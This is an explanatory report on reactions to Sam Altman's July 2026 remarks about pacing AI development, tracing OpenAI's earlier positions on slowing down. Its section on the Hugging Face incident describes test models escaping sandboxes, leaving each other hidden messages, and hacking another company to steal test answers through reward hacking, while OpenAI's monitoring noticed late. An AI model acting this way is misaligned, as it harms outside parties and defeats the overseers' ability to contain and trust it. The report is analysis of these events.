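# How Sam Altman's July 2026 remarks on pacing AI were received

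## What did Altman say in July 2026, and what prompted it?

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind the ChatGPT chatbot (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). On 28 July 2026, the podcast Invest Like the Best published an interview in which he said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". He was discussing a breach that OpenAI had disclosed a week earlier, in which models it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. On 29 July, he used the word "pace" again with reporters in Washington and declined to use a stronger word. Many journalists and commentators saw these remarks as a change of course for a company they associated with speed.

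OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta are among the frontier labs, the small group of companies that train frontier models, meaning the most capable AI models at a given time. In testimony to the US Senate in 2025, Altman said he and his co-founders had formed OpenAI more than ten years earlier, when AI was a niche tool for researchers. He said its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. He admitted that the term is weakly defined, and took it to mean roughly a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems at human level in many fields.

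People who want AI to advance more slowly use several terms, and the differences matter for understanding Altman's remarks. Pacing, his own word, means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance, without necessarily stopping. A pause is a temporary halt to training or releasing some or all models. Deceleration, or "decel" in slang, means favouring slower AI development in general, and the term describes a camp as much as a policy. Members of the opposite camp are called accelerationists.

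### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. The models worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to keep their actions away from the outside world. They ran without some of the safeguards on OpenAI's public products because the aim was to find the upper limit of their abilities. Some of the models got out onto the open internet and inferred that Hugging Face, which runs an online repository where developers share AI models and data, might hold the answers to the test. They then broke into its systems to get the answers. In its disclosure of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) attributed the breach to a combination of models that included GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, and a more capable unreleased model.

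OpenAI published a fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 26 August. It attributes most of the activity to the unreleased model, an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. Many copies of the model were running as agents, programs that carry out long tasks without step-by-step instruction. Agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to leave messages for one another, shared what they had learned and divided up the work, though a few declined to take part.

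The agents broke in to try to raise their test scores. Researchers call this behaviour reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by a route its designers did not intend. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages during the breach came from those 198. The agents seldom gave up on a task, even one that looked impossible, which left cheating as the remaining option. OpenAI found that the break-in did not improve their scores.

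Early accounts differ on who noticed the intrusion first. OpenAI's July post credited its own security team with discovering the activity internally and Hugging Face's team with detecting and stopping it on Hugging Face's side. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI linked it to the company's own testing, and had already reported it to law enforcement. OpenAI's August chronology supports this. The agents were running code on Hugging Face's servers by 11 July, and Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, its investigators made the connection on 20 July, and the company told Hugging Face and the public on 21 July.

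In late May, an OpenAI team had seen an agent using the message channel, and reaching the internet when it should not have, but the people in charge of the later security response did not know the significance of what the team had seen. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring system it has since adopted, which was not running on these tests, would have alerted its staff more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face's systems. The case for going slower therefore rested both on what the models could do and on how late OpenAI was to notice them doing it.

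### The podcast remarks

In his first public comment, posted on social media on 21 July, Altman said that OpenAI had had "a significant security incident during evaluation of our models", as quoted by Fatimah. He spoke more personally on Patrick O'Shaughnessy's podcast, where, Forkast reports, he called it "an extremely sci-fi cyber incident" and said it was the first security incident he had felt viscerally. Nolan (2026) reports in *As the AI industry calls for help to “pace” AI development* that he was surprised more people had not felt it the same way. He then said that OpenAI had paused training, that it had to work out how to secure its sandboxes, and that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society had time to "harden" around the new levels of capability.

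According to the show notes, the Hugging Face segment ran from 14:39 to 17:46, about three minutes of a conversation that lasted nearly an hour. Much of the rest concerned growth, including a plan to build a gigawatt of new computing capacity every week. Altman had not come to announce a policy, and the sentence that made the headlines was loosely worded, as speech often is.

With "may have to," Altman said only that circumstances might force "us" to slow down, which is weaker than a plan or a recommendation. The sentence doesn't specify what level of capability would trigger a slowdown, when it would happen or how speed would be measured. It is also unclear who "we" are. If Altman meant OpenAI, the sentence comes close to a warning to his own investors and customers. If he meant the industry, or humanity, he was describing a coordination problem in which OpenAI is one party among several.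 The second reading fits the rest of the sentence better, since the beneficiary is society. It also fits the economics. CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development* observed that slowing down runs counter to the business goals of competing companies, and a lab that slowed alone would mostly lose its place to a rival.

The verb "pace" is vague, but it differs from "pause". A lab that spends six months testing each model before it trains the next is pacing, even if its computers never stand idle, while a lab that halts one training run for three weeks and then makes up the time has only paused. Altman drew part of this distinction in September, when he wrote that pacing is not stopping (Constantin 2026, *Sam Altman*). On the same day as the interview, employees of the frontier labs published their Pacing the Frontier statement, which asked the US government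 to support tools for slowing AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* suggested that Altman might have been covertly alluding to the statement, because the language was similar. That is a guess, though a reasonable one given that OpenAI's researchers had helped to draft the statement.

"Harden" comes from computer security, where to harden a system is to remove its weaknesses before an attacker finds them. Altman applied the term to society as a whole, including the hospitals, banks and software firms that would face models like the ones OpenAI had just failed to contain. On this argument, the reason for waiting ends once defenders have repaired the weaknesses that a new model can find, at least until the next model. Those repairs would not be enough for someone who fears that AI will escape human control altogether. Nolan transcribes Altman's phrase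 as "these new capability levels", while Forkast has "some of these", which would limit the concern to certain abilities, presumably those useful for hacking.

A week earlier, in its disclosure of 21 July, OpenAI had said the main lesson was that security and safety "must keep pace with rapidly advancing capabilities". That wording expects safeguards to keep up with capabilities, whereas Altman's sentence allows that capabilities might have to wait. This is probably the most substantial thing he said, and by late August OpenAI had adopted similar language. Its account of the incident describes keeping safeguards ahead of the risks, "including pacing capabilities when needed".

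Altman also worried that coordination between companies could look like regulatory capture, in which established companies shape rules to burden rivals more than themselves, or collusion, in which competitors agree to hold back at their customers' expense. Both suspicions are plausible, because if every lab slows by the same amount, the leading labs keep their lead, and a newcomer may find the rules harder to meet than they do. The worry may help explain why Altman took the subject to the government, since companies are in a safer position following a public rule than making a private agreement.

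### Paused, deactivated or delayed

OpenAI's and Altman's accounts of what the company had already done by the time of the interview changed from one week to the next, which makes the facts harder to establish.

A separate episode adds to the confusion. On 20 July, the day before the Hugging Face disclosure, OpenAI said it had paused a pre-release model after the model escaped a sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) treats the two incidents as distinct. Writing about Hugging Face on 21 July, OpenAI said it was imposing strict controls on its infrastructure "at the cost of research velocity" while it repaired the weaknesses, but it did not mention a halt to training.

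On 28 July, Altman said on the podcast, "We paused training." Forkast took him to mean training on the model involved, whereas Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported more broadly that the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training. OpenAI updated its disclosure the same day to say that the model was an internal research prototype, never intended for release, which the company had deactivated, encrypted and restricted from research access. On 29 July, Altman told reporters that the deactivation was permanent. According to the August account, OpenAI quarantined the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and delayed its frontier runs of reinforcement learning, training in which a model attempts tasks and the process strengthens whatever scored well. The account also describes a pause in such training on models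 meant for release.

These statements can be reconciled. OpenAI locked the prototype away and delayed other training while it made repairs. Going by the August wording, this affected more than one model, so Forkast's reading looks too narrow. But delaying some training falls short of a general stop, and nothing OpenAI said in July showed that all training had stopped. "Permanently deactivated" could also mislead, since OpenAI encrypted and quarantined the model but still has it.

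Locking up one model may not have removed much of the danger. Nolan quotes a post by Nathan Calvin, general counsel at the advocacy group Encode AI, warning that such statements could give false assurance because reward hacking depends much more on training methods than on any particular model. Supporting his view, OpenAI's investigators later found that complex cheating had become more frequent during a training run that contributed to the prototype, and that the training had reinforced it.

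OpenAI may have chosen the July pause out of caution, or its own rules may have required it. Its Preparedness Framework, a voluntary safety policy, commits the company to halting a model's development at a "Critical" level of risk until adequate safeguards exist. Nolan reports that several outside safety experts thought the incident might have reached that level. At the time, OpenAI neither confirmed nor denied this, and said it would take the matter to its internal safety bodies after completing its review.

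### At the Capitol

Altman spent the rest of that week in Washington, showing OpenAI's next family of models to senior officials, including the Treasury and Commerce secretaries. On 29 July, a reporter at the Capitol asked him whether he planned to talk to the White House about decelerating AI development. *AI #179 Part 2*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes his reply: "I wouldn't use the word deceleration". Altman added that there had already been talk of "the need to pace it" as models grow more capable. He thought this was in everyone's interest.

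The reply is firmer than the podcast in that "may have to" has become a "need", and the subject has reached the White House. But Altman tied the need to models getting more capable, which puts most of it in the future, and he refused the word that would have placed him among those who want AI to slow down as such. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that the talks were about building tools to pace AI development so that the government could use them later if it needed to, which is compatible with developing AI quickly now.

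Semafor's *Altman says he supports AI regulation* (2026) reported that he supported legislation to slow AI development, but his quoted words do not go that far. According to one reporter's list of his answers, which thezvi reprints, he said that he was not there to discuss specific bills. According to the same list, he was open to mandatory testing of models before release, though he said the "right version matters a lot", and thought that independent federal auditing made a lot of sense. PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Voices Support for Federal AI Guardrails During DC Visit*, drawing on Politico, reported a weaker answer on testing, in which Altman did not commit to supporting mandatory vetting but called it important that the government be able to test models with new levels of capability. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI's models might have hacked other systems besides those already disclosed,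 he said that they could have.

The table sets out how far his words in those two days bound OpenAI to anything.

| Subject | What Altman said, 28–29 July | Commitment for OpenAI | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of development | "We" may have to pace it | None; no trigger, date or measure | Nolan |
| OpenAI's own training | The company had paused it | None on how long, or on terms for restarting | Nolan |
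| The research prototype | Permanently deactivated | Yes, to keep it out of use | Nolan |
| Tools for pacing | Discussed with the White House | Support for building them, no promise to slow down | Axios |
| Mandatory testing before release | Open to it, in the right version | None | thezvi, PYMNTS |
| Independent federal audits | Make a lot of sense | Approval in principle | thezvi |
| Release of the next model | "Not sure" when or whether | None, either to release or to hold back | PYMNTS |

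## Did OpenAI have a speed-first stance before July 2026?

Calling the July remarks a break assumes that OpenAI had until then taken a speed-first stance, the view that building and releasing models quickly is good for the company and for society. Observers applied that label based on Altman's answer to a 2023 call for a pause, what he told Congress in 2025 and the company's lobbying. But OpenAI had also been writing about slowing down since 2018, sometimes in the same documents where it explained why it had to stay ahead.

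### The Charter and iterative deployment

In its 2018 Charter, a short statement of its principles, OpenAI worried that the last stages of building AGI would become a race that left no time for safety precautions. If another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI first, OpenAI said it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

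This is a striking promise for a company, but a narrow one. It applies only if OpenAI judges that a rival is both ahead and well-intentioned, so it doesn't apply while OpenAI thinks it is in the lead. The Charter also makes the opposite argument, that OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to influence how AGI affects society, since advocating for good policy would not be enough. The company therefore treated keeping up as part of its safety strategy from the beginning.

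Iterative deployment came a little later. This is the policy of releasing successive models early so that society adapts and faults show up in use. Altman (2026) writes in *Our principles* that the policy grew out of OpenAI's worry about releasing the weights of GPT-2, an early language model. He now considers that worry misplaced, but counts the policy among the most important things the company has worked out.

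*Planning for AGI and beyond*, which OpenAI published in February 2023, contains the fullest defence of releasing weaker systems first. OpenAI argued that a gradual transition to AGI is better than a sudden one because it gives people and institutions time to understand what is happening and to regulate AI while the stakes are fairly low. The company also said that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, so it was very difficult to plan without experience of real use. It added that releasing weaker systems first would leave fewer situations in which the world has only one chance to get things right.

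Iterative deployment favours early and frequent release, and critics tend to read it as a euphemism for shipping fast. The argument for it concerns how often a lab releases models, which is separate from how fast its models improve. If capabilities are going to rise at a given rate regardless, ten small releases are easier to absorb than one large one. But releases can raise that rate by bringing in revenue and provoking competitors, and OpenAI itself listed "accelerating an unsafe race" among the possible downsides of deployment. The policy also does little to help when a model causes damage before its release, as happened at Hugging Face.

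In the same document, OpenAI wrote that a slower takeoff, meaning a slower climb from AGI to something far more capable, would be easier to make safe. It said coordination between labs "to slow down at critical junctures" would probably be important. Even if the technical problems did not require slowing down, it might be needed "to give society enough time to adapt". Altman made nearly the same point on the podcast in 2026 when he said society needed time to harden. OpenAI added that at some point it might be important for the most advanced labs to agree to limit how fast they increased the computing power used to create new models.

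*OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, a reply on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compared the company to an oil firm that doesn't regret its past drilling and has no plans to stop, but intends to do an amazing job on climate change at some indefinite date. The comparison identifies a real fault in OpenAI's document. It has no test for when "some point" has arrived, so a company with an interest in waiting can always conclude that it hasn't.

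### The pause letter

Within a month, on 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential threats, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which eventually drew more than 31,000 signatures. It asked every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It said the pause should be public and verifiable and cover all the key companies, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the companies would not act quickly. The letter quoted OpenAI's statement that "at some point" it may be important to limit the growth of computing power, and replied, "We agree. That point is now."

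Altman responded to the letter on 13 April, speaking by video to an event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He said it was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause", according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's CEO Says Company Isn't Training GPT-5 and 'Won't For Some Time'*, which quotes The Verge. Gizmodo's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Says There's No Chat GPT-5 to Worry About…Yet* reports that an earlier version of the letter had claimed OpenAI was already training GPT-5. Altman denied this and said that "in that sense" the letter was "sort of silly".

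The rest of his answer was friendlier. Fox News quotes him as saying, "There's parts of the thrust that I really agree with." He pointed out that OpenAI had spent more than six months studying GPT-4's safety after it finished training the model, and that the safety bar had to rise as capabilities grew more serious. But he did not think the letter was the best way to address the issue.

If Altman's statements about GPT-5 were true, OpenAI was going to wait longer to train its next flagship model than the letter asked, which makes the episode odder than it looks. In April he said that OpenAI would not train the model for some time. In May he told the Senate, under oath according to the notes in *Some quotes from Tuesday's Senate hearing on AI*, that the company had no plans to train it in the next six months. The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023) reports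 that in June he said there was a lot of work to do first and mentioned safety audits.

There are reasons not to make too much of that. The Decoder notes that Morgan Stanley had claimed in a February analysis, based on sales of Nvidia's chips, that GPT-5 was already being trained. OpenAI also kept extending GPT-4. Gizmodo pointed to a plug-in from late March that let the model browse the internet, and remarked that a company can make a system more capable without giving it a new number. In April 2023 Altman was apparently in no hurry to train GPT-5, but he would not promise outsiders that OpenAI would wait, or let them check whether it was waiting.

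### May 2023

Altman made his strongest statements in favour of restraint before 2026 the next month, when he testified to a Senate subcommittee on 16 May. In Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, Senator Lindsey Graham asks whether companies should need a licence for tools like Altman's, and Altman answers, "Yeah. We've been calling for this." Graham then suggests an agency that could take away a company's licence and put it out of business. "Clearly that should be part of what an agency can do," Altman says. IBM's representative, who also testified, did not want a new agency, so Altman was asking for more regulation than at least one of his peers.

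A licence restricts who may build AI and slows development only as a side effect. Six days later, in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote about speed directly. They wanted the leading labs to coordinate on systems dramatically more capable than AGI, which they thought conceivable within ten years. Governments could set up a joint project that many existing efforts would join, or the labs could agree to limit "the rate of growth in AI capability at the frontier" to a certain amount per year.

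A body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, would support such an agreement. It could inspect any AI effort above a certain size, demand audits and restrict deployment. The proposal expressed hope that tracking computing power and energy use would make this workable. It exempted less capable models from licences and audits. It included the systems of the day in that category and described their risks as comparable to those of other internet technologies.

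They also explained why they would not simply stop. Superintelligence was getting cheaper to build every year and more groups were trying to build it, so preventing it would take something like a global surveillance regime, and even that might fail. This is a much weaker argument against a speed limit than against a ban, which is presumably why they could propose a speed limit a few paragraphs earlier.

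That proposal is a form of pacing, and in one respect it goes further than the podcast did. In 2023 Altman endorsed a yearly limit backed by an inspectorate, whereas in 2026 he said only that "we" might have to pace development. The idea would probably not have seemed new to anyone who had read the 2023 post.

On 30 May he also signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) noted that the 22-word statement was hardly more nuanced than the letter he had criticised for lacking nuance. The new statement did not, however, require its signatories to do anything specific.

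### Lobbying and the race with China

Most of the evidence for a speed-first stance comes from the two years that followed. In 2024 OpenAI lobbied against SB 1047, a California bill to set safety standards for frontier AI companies. The legislature passed the bill, but the governor vetoed it. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*, a column from April 2026, lists this lobbying alongside other examples. OpenAI lobbied the European Union to weaken its AI Act. During the debate over SB 53, a later California bill on transparency, it had a sheriff deliver a subpoena to the home of a non-profit advocate who supported the bill, as part of an inquiry into whether Elon Musk was funding or directing such groups. It also backed an Illinois bill that would protect it from liability for serious harm if it had published safety reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly.

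Platformer concluded that OpenAI had fought regulation "at every turn". The columnist discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, but the individual episodes do not depend on his opinion of them. They show that OpenAI resisted outside constraint, but less clearly that it wanted to go fast. A company may object to a safety bill because of its cost, its liability rules or the prospect of fifty different state laws, so OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 is weak evidence about speed on its own.

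Altman's testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee on 8 May 2025 is much better evidence, because there he talked explicitly about speed. At the hearing, called "Winning the AI Race", he asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down" (Lima-Strong, 2025, in *Transcript*). He wanted a single, light-touch federal framework that "lets us move with the speed that this moment calls for" (PC Gamer, *OpenAI CEO whines to Congress about pesky regulations once more*). When a senator asked whether the government's standards institute, NIST, needed to set standards for AI, the other three witnesses said yes, but Altman said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful."

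Altman's reason was China. Asked how far ahead the United States was, he replied that it was hard to say but "not a huge amount of time" (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could 'slow down' U.S.*). If the lead is short, a delay of even some months might hand it to an authoritarian government, and any safety gained by the delay would be lost when a less scrupulous power set the terms. On this argument, pacing by American companies is dangerous unless China slows down too. In his written statement (Altman, 2025, *Testimony of Sam Altman*), he added that the time needed to improve a model kept shrinking, that he saw no reason for this to stop soon, and that the country needed much more infrastructure. He cited Stargate, the $500 billion data-centre project that OpenAI had announced with Oracle and SoftBank.

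The most quoted word from the hearing was "disastrous". According to Lima-Strong's summary, Altman applied it to proposals that developers vet their systems before release. But he was answering a more loaded question. In the machine transcript at Coconote, Senator Ted Cruz asks how harmful it would be if America followed the European Union and created "a heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process", which few witnesses would have defended. Elsewhere in the hearing, Altman agreed that a risk-based approach to regulation made sense and said that of course there needed to be some guardrails.

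Still, a licence that an agency can withhold is a form of prior approval, and Altman had been enthusiastic about one two years earlier. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy analyst quoted by thezvi in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, drew this contrast and guessed that Altman was doing his best to represent his business and fit in with the prevailing mood. That seems about right, since the president had changed and Altman talked about winning, as the committee wanted. Goldman goes a little too far in reporting a notable absence of references to safety, because Altman's written statement, four pages mostly about growth, does include a short passage saying that AGI will not reach its potential unless it is safe.

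In June 2025 Altman published "The Gentle Singularity", an essay that commentators often cite as the purest expression of his optimism. He wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started," as quoted in TechRadar's *We will learn quickly and course-correct*. He added that humanity was close to building digital superintelligence and that so far it was much less weird than one might expect. The tone is calm rather than alarmed, but these lines are a forecast, and Altman could believe AI was advancing quickly without wanting it to go faster.

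In October 2025, OpenAI announced the goal of building a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. This is a step towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their more capable successors, and few projects would speed AI up more. Yet less than two weeks later, in November, the company published recommendations on superintelligence that included shared standards among the frontier labs and public oversight (Rediff, 2025). *OpenAI Warns of 'Potentially Catastrophic' Superintelligence Risk, Outlines Safety Push*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news, adds that the recommendations left open the option of slowing development.

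### The first half of 2026

OpenAI's emphasis had shifted again by spring 2026. In February, Altman said the world was not prepared. On 26 April he published *Our principles*, which restates what OpenAI stands for and can be compared with the Charter. He wrote that he expected periods when OpenAI would have to work with governments, international agencies and other labs to make sure they had "sufficiently solved serious alignment, safety, or societal problems before proceeding further".

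"Before proceeding further" is strong language and suggests a halt, whereas most of the earlier documents suggest slowing down. But the new text does not include the promise to stop competing with a safer rival, and Altman offered no threshold like the Charter's two-year test. Euronews (2026) compared the two documents and noted how much of the newer one concerns spreading AI widely and letting society adapt to each new level of capability. TechRadar argued that the principles gave the company more freedom than it had before, and that safety "implies restraint" while the scale Altman wanted implied speed. Altman acknowledged that buying huge amounts of computing power on relatively small revenue might "look weird", but defended it as the way to universal prosperity.

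80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, a podcast episode about the company's corporate restructuring, reports that the restructuring preserved the Charter, including the old promise to stop and assist. However, Altman no longer echoes the Charter when he explains the company's principles.

OpenAI's lobbying changed too. In a policy agenda dated 3 June, OpenAI (2026) supported SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315, describing all three as laws about transparency, incident reporting and accountability. It asked Congress to require the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate the most capable models and to monitor progress towards recursive self-improvement. Under its proposal, federal law would override state laws on the same risks. This position differs sharply from the earlier claim to senators that standards were unnecessary. However, the agenda does not propose any limit on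 how fast capabilities grow, though it covers topics ranging from deepfakes to electricity tariffs.

In *Built for broad benefit*, dated 8 June, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for an international organisation to coordinate the leading AI efforts (Altman and Pachocki, 2026). Some coverage gives the post's title as "Built to benefit everyone". They wrote that one of the organisation's goals should be to let the world take coordinated action, "including slowing frontier development when needed", so that safety, alignment and society's resilience could keep pace. They also wrote that commercial and national competition created incentives that were hard to escape.

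The first of the three company goals in the same post was to build an automated AI researcher. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* said that the call for a possible slowdown sat "somewhat awkwardly" beside such ambitions. It also described a retreat from the company's position the previous autumn, since Altman and Pachocki now expected only "a significant fraction" of research to be done by AI working with humans. They argue that making AI systems safe is itself a hard research problem, and that people will need AI's help to solve it in time. That may well be true, but a machine able to do alignment research can presumably do capabilities research as well, and they offered no way of ensuring that alignment research would get ahead.

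Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* noted that Anthropic had published a similar statement that month, the week before OpenAI's. TechRadar's *Entirely automating everything is not the future we want* described the OpenAI post as a break from the company's recent push for more capable models, seven weeks before the podcast led other journalists to report such a break. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported on 2 July that Altman was said to be behind a proposal for an international forum on AI standards at a G7 summit in France, where executives of the main labs met world leaders. It added that enforcement was the open question, because inspectors cannot observe a training run as they can an enrichment plant.

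### Words, lobbying and releases

Most of OpenAI's writing about slowing down left the decision to a group. The table lists who would have had to act and when, and includes the Preparedness Framework's rule on "Critical" risk.

| Document | Who would slow down or stop | When |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Charter, 2018 | OpenAI alone, by joining a rival | A safety-conscious rival is close to AGI |
| *Planning for AGI and beyond*, February 2023 | The leading labs together | At "critical junctures", undefined |
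| *Governance of superintelligence*, May 2023 | The leading labs, with an international body behind them | Continuously, under a yearly limit with no figure attached |
| Preparedness Framework | OpenAI alone | A model reaches "Critical" risk without adequate safeguards |
| *Our principles*, April 2026 | OpenAI, with governments and other labs | Serious problems remain unsolved |
| *Built for broad benefit*, June 2026 | The world, through an international organisation | "When needed" |

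Only the Charter and the Preparedness Framework commit OpenAI to do anything by itself, and both make allowance for competitors. The Charter's promise depends on who the rival is, and the framework permits OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protections (The Rundown AI, 2026). This position is coherent, given what a lab stands to lose by slowing alone, but in practice it lets a company favour slowing down for years without ever having to do it.

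"Speed-first" is therefore a poor description of OpenAI's statements, with the large exception of 2025. Altman had raised the possibility of slowing AI in writing in 2023 and again in the spring and summer of 2026. How prominently he raised it, and to whom, varied. He proposed licences when senators were worried about AI, but argued for speed when they were worried about China.

The "speed-first" label fits OpenAI's lobbying better, at least until early 2026. The company opposed or tried to weaken several of the rules that governments proposed, while supporting an international regime that did not exist. By June it was backing transparency laws and compulsory federal testing. These measures might delay a particular model, but they were not designed to restrain frontier AI development as a whole.

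OpenAI's releases are harder to judge, because a lab's pace depends on models the public never sees. The clearest case of restraint is GPT-4, which OpenAI held back for more than six months. It also held back GPT-2, though Altman has since called the worry behind that decision a mistake. The steady succession of models that iterative deployment requires, the plan to automate research and the Stargate data centres suggest a preference for speed. Committing hundreds of billions of dollars to computing capacity is a bet on growth, and it would be expensive to leave the machines idle while society caught up.

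## What did TechCrunch say about the remarks?

In July, the technology news site TechCrunch reported Altman's remarks under the headline "Sam Altman is ready to decelerate". The hosts of its podcast, Equity, then discussed the remarks together with the Hugging Face breach. On 2 August one of the hosts, Anthony Ha, published excerpts from the discussion in an article titled "Sam Altman and AI's decel debate". The discussion is much more doubtful in tone than the July headline.

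That headline also goes further than Altman did. He said only that "we may have to pace" development, and he turned down the word "deceleration". "Ready to decelerate" implies that he is willing to slow down, not just that it may be necessary, and it associates him with a group he was trying to keep his distance from. Headlines have little room for qualifications, but many people read only the headline.

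### Where the "pivot" reading appears

TechCrunch's description of the podcast episode began "After years of pushing full speed ahead on AI". The phrase presents the remarks as a pivot, with Altman having second thoughts after OpenAI spent years moving fast. The description gives no examples, presumably because TechCrunch expected no listener to object. The phrase fits Altman's 2025 testimony and the Stargate data centres well enough, but it leaves out the yearly limit on capability growth that he and his co-founders proposed in 2023.

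The rest of the description is more tentative. TechCrunch writes that Altman suggested "maybe" the industry should pace itself, and promises to discuss whether the industry is ready to slow down "or just spooked". If it is just spooked, the pivot can be expected to end when the fear passes.

In a show of more than half an hour, the hosts spent just under four minutes on Altman's remarks, slightly longer on the hack, and about three minutes on responsibility and regulation, according to the chapter times. The chapter on his remarks is titled "Sam Altman calls for pacing the frontier", which merges his sentence with the employees' Pacing the Frontier statement. Altman's name was not on that statement when Astral Codex Ten checked the signatures shortly after publication.

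Recall's *Sam Altman isn't the only one who wants to pump the brakes* (2026), an automated summary of the episode's video, gives a fuller idea of the conversation but does not identify the speakers. According to the summary, some people took the change in Altman's rhetoric as an embrace of a "decelerationist" message. It then describes the remarks as a call for pacing and questions whether the labs would stay cautious. So the hosts started from the view that Altman had changed his position and spent most of their time qualifying it.

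### Whether the caution would last

Sean O'Kane thought the remarks might mark an inflection point, but he stressed that Altman had asked for pacing and not a pause. He also expected the labs to reverse their caution when their incentives changed.

The two points support each other. Outsiders can at least ask whether a company that promised a pause has stopped training, but a company that has only spoken of pacing can speed up again without breaking its word, so a reversal might be hard to notice or prove. OpenAI also had an obvious reason to sound careful in late July, because it had just let its models break into another company. That reason would fade, but the need for revenue, which the hosts also discussed, would remain.

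The weakness in O'Kane's forecast is its assumption that incentives push only towards speed. In September Altman gave a partly commercial and political reason for caution. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026), a Bloomberg report, says he accepted that shifting focus to safety would mean giving something up, but thought it would be worth it to maintain confidence that American companies were developing AI responsibly. A lab needs permission to build data centres and customers willing to let its agents into their systems, and it could lose both after another breach. However, an incentive to keep people's confidence is partly an incentive to look careful, and it is strongest just after an accident.

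Kirsten Korosec replied to O'Kane that OpenAI had also backed a petition, the Pacing the Frontier statement, which makes it harder to dismiss the podcast remark as one man's passing mood. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of the leading labs signed, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. TechCrunch accurately wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic had "come out in support", but Recall's summary wrongly lists the companies as signatories. Only individuals signed, and OpenAI reposted the statement from its corporate account in terms that Astral Codex Ten read as an official endorsement.

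But the petition asks for less than Korosec's answer requires. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* noted that it does not call for a stop or a pause. The petition, reprinted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the*, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. OpenAI could endorse that request without delaying any training runs. The signatories also share O'Kane's diagnosis. They write that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally.

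Korosec's evidence shows that many people besides Altman shared the worry, but not that OpenAI would act on it once doing so hurt the company. The petition would affect O'Kane's forecast only if governments built and used the tools, because a lab would lose much less by slowing down if every lab faced the same limit.

The hosts used Elon Musk as an example of how such an arrangement could fail. According to Recall, they said he had moved from his early caution as a co-founder of OpenAI to an accelerationist position, and they expected him to oppose legal mandates. They thought he could undermine any restraint the other labs agreed on if his companies' AI products became competitive and widely used. They also considered existing federal oversight too weak to ensure responsible development.

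### Faster, slower or somewhere else

Ha objected that a choice between faster and slower assumes AI can develop along only one path, and that nobody asked where it should lead. If there are several paths, people can also argue about what companies build, who may use it and what protections come with it.

Other parts of the episode suggest what he might have had in mind. One proposal was that a company whose models can help with cyberattacks should commit equal resources to defending against them. Another, from Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, was that OpenAI should be radically transparent after incidents. The hosts also discussed librarians who run workshops on removing AI features from phones and search engines. The attendees' view of AI does not fit on a scale from fast to slow.

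The objection is weak against Altman, who had also refused to call himself a decelerationist and wanted time specifically so that society could "harden". It applies better to TechCrunch's own headlines, which used "decelerate" and "decel".

Ha's other point was that poor security at the test site had let the model out. TechCrunch blames "sloppy security" as much as the model. Recall's summary puts more of the blame on human error. It reports that OpenAI had failed to cut the site off from the internet, that security researchers found the attack "loud and messy", and that it should have been easy to prevent. On this view, the breach shows a need for better security, and Altman drew too large a lesson from it.

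This is half right, because a noisy attack can still be highly capable. Forkast reported that the model used several zero-day exploits, which are attacks on flaws that nobody has had the chance to repair, and *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reported that it gained administrator control over parts of Hugging Face's internal systems. How secure a test site needs to be depends on the model being tested, so a site that was adequate for last year's models may be sloppy for this year's.

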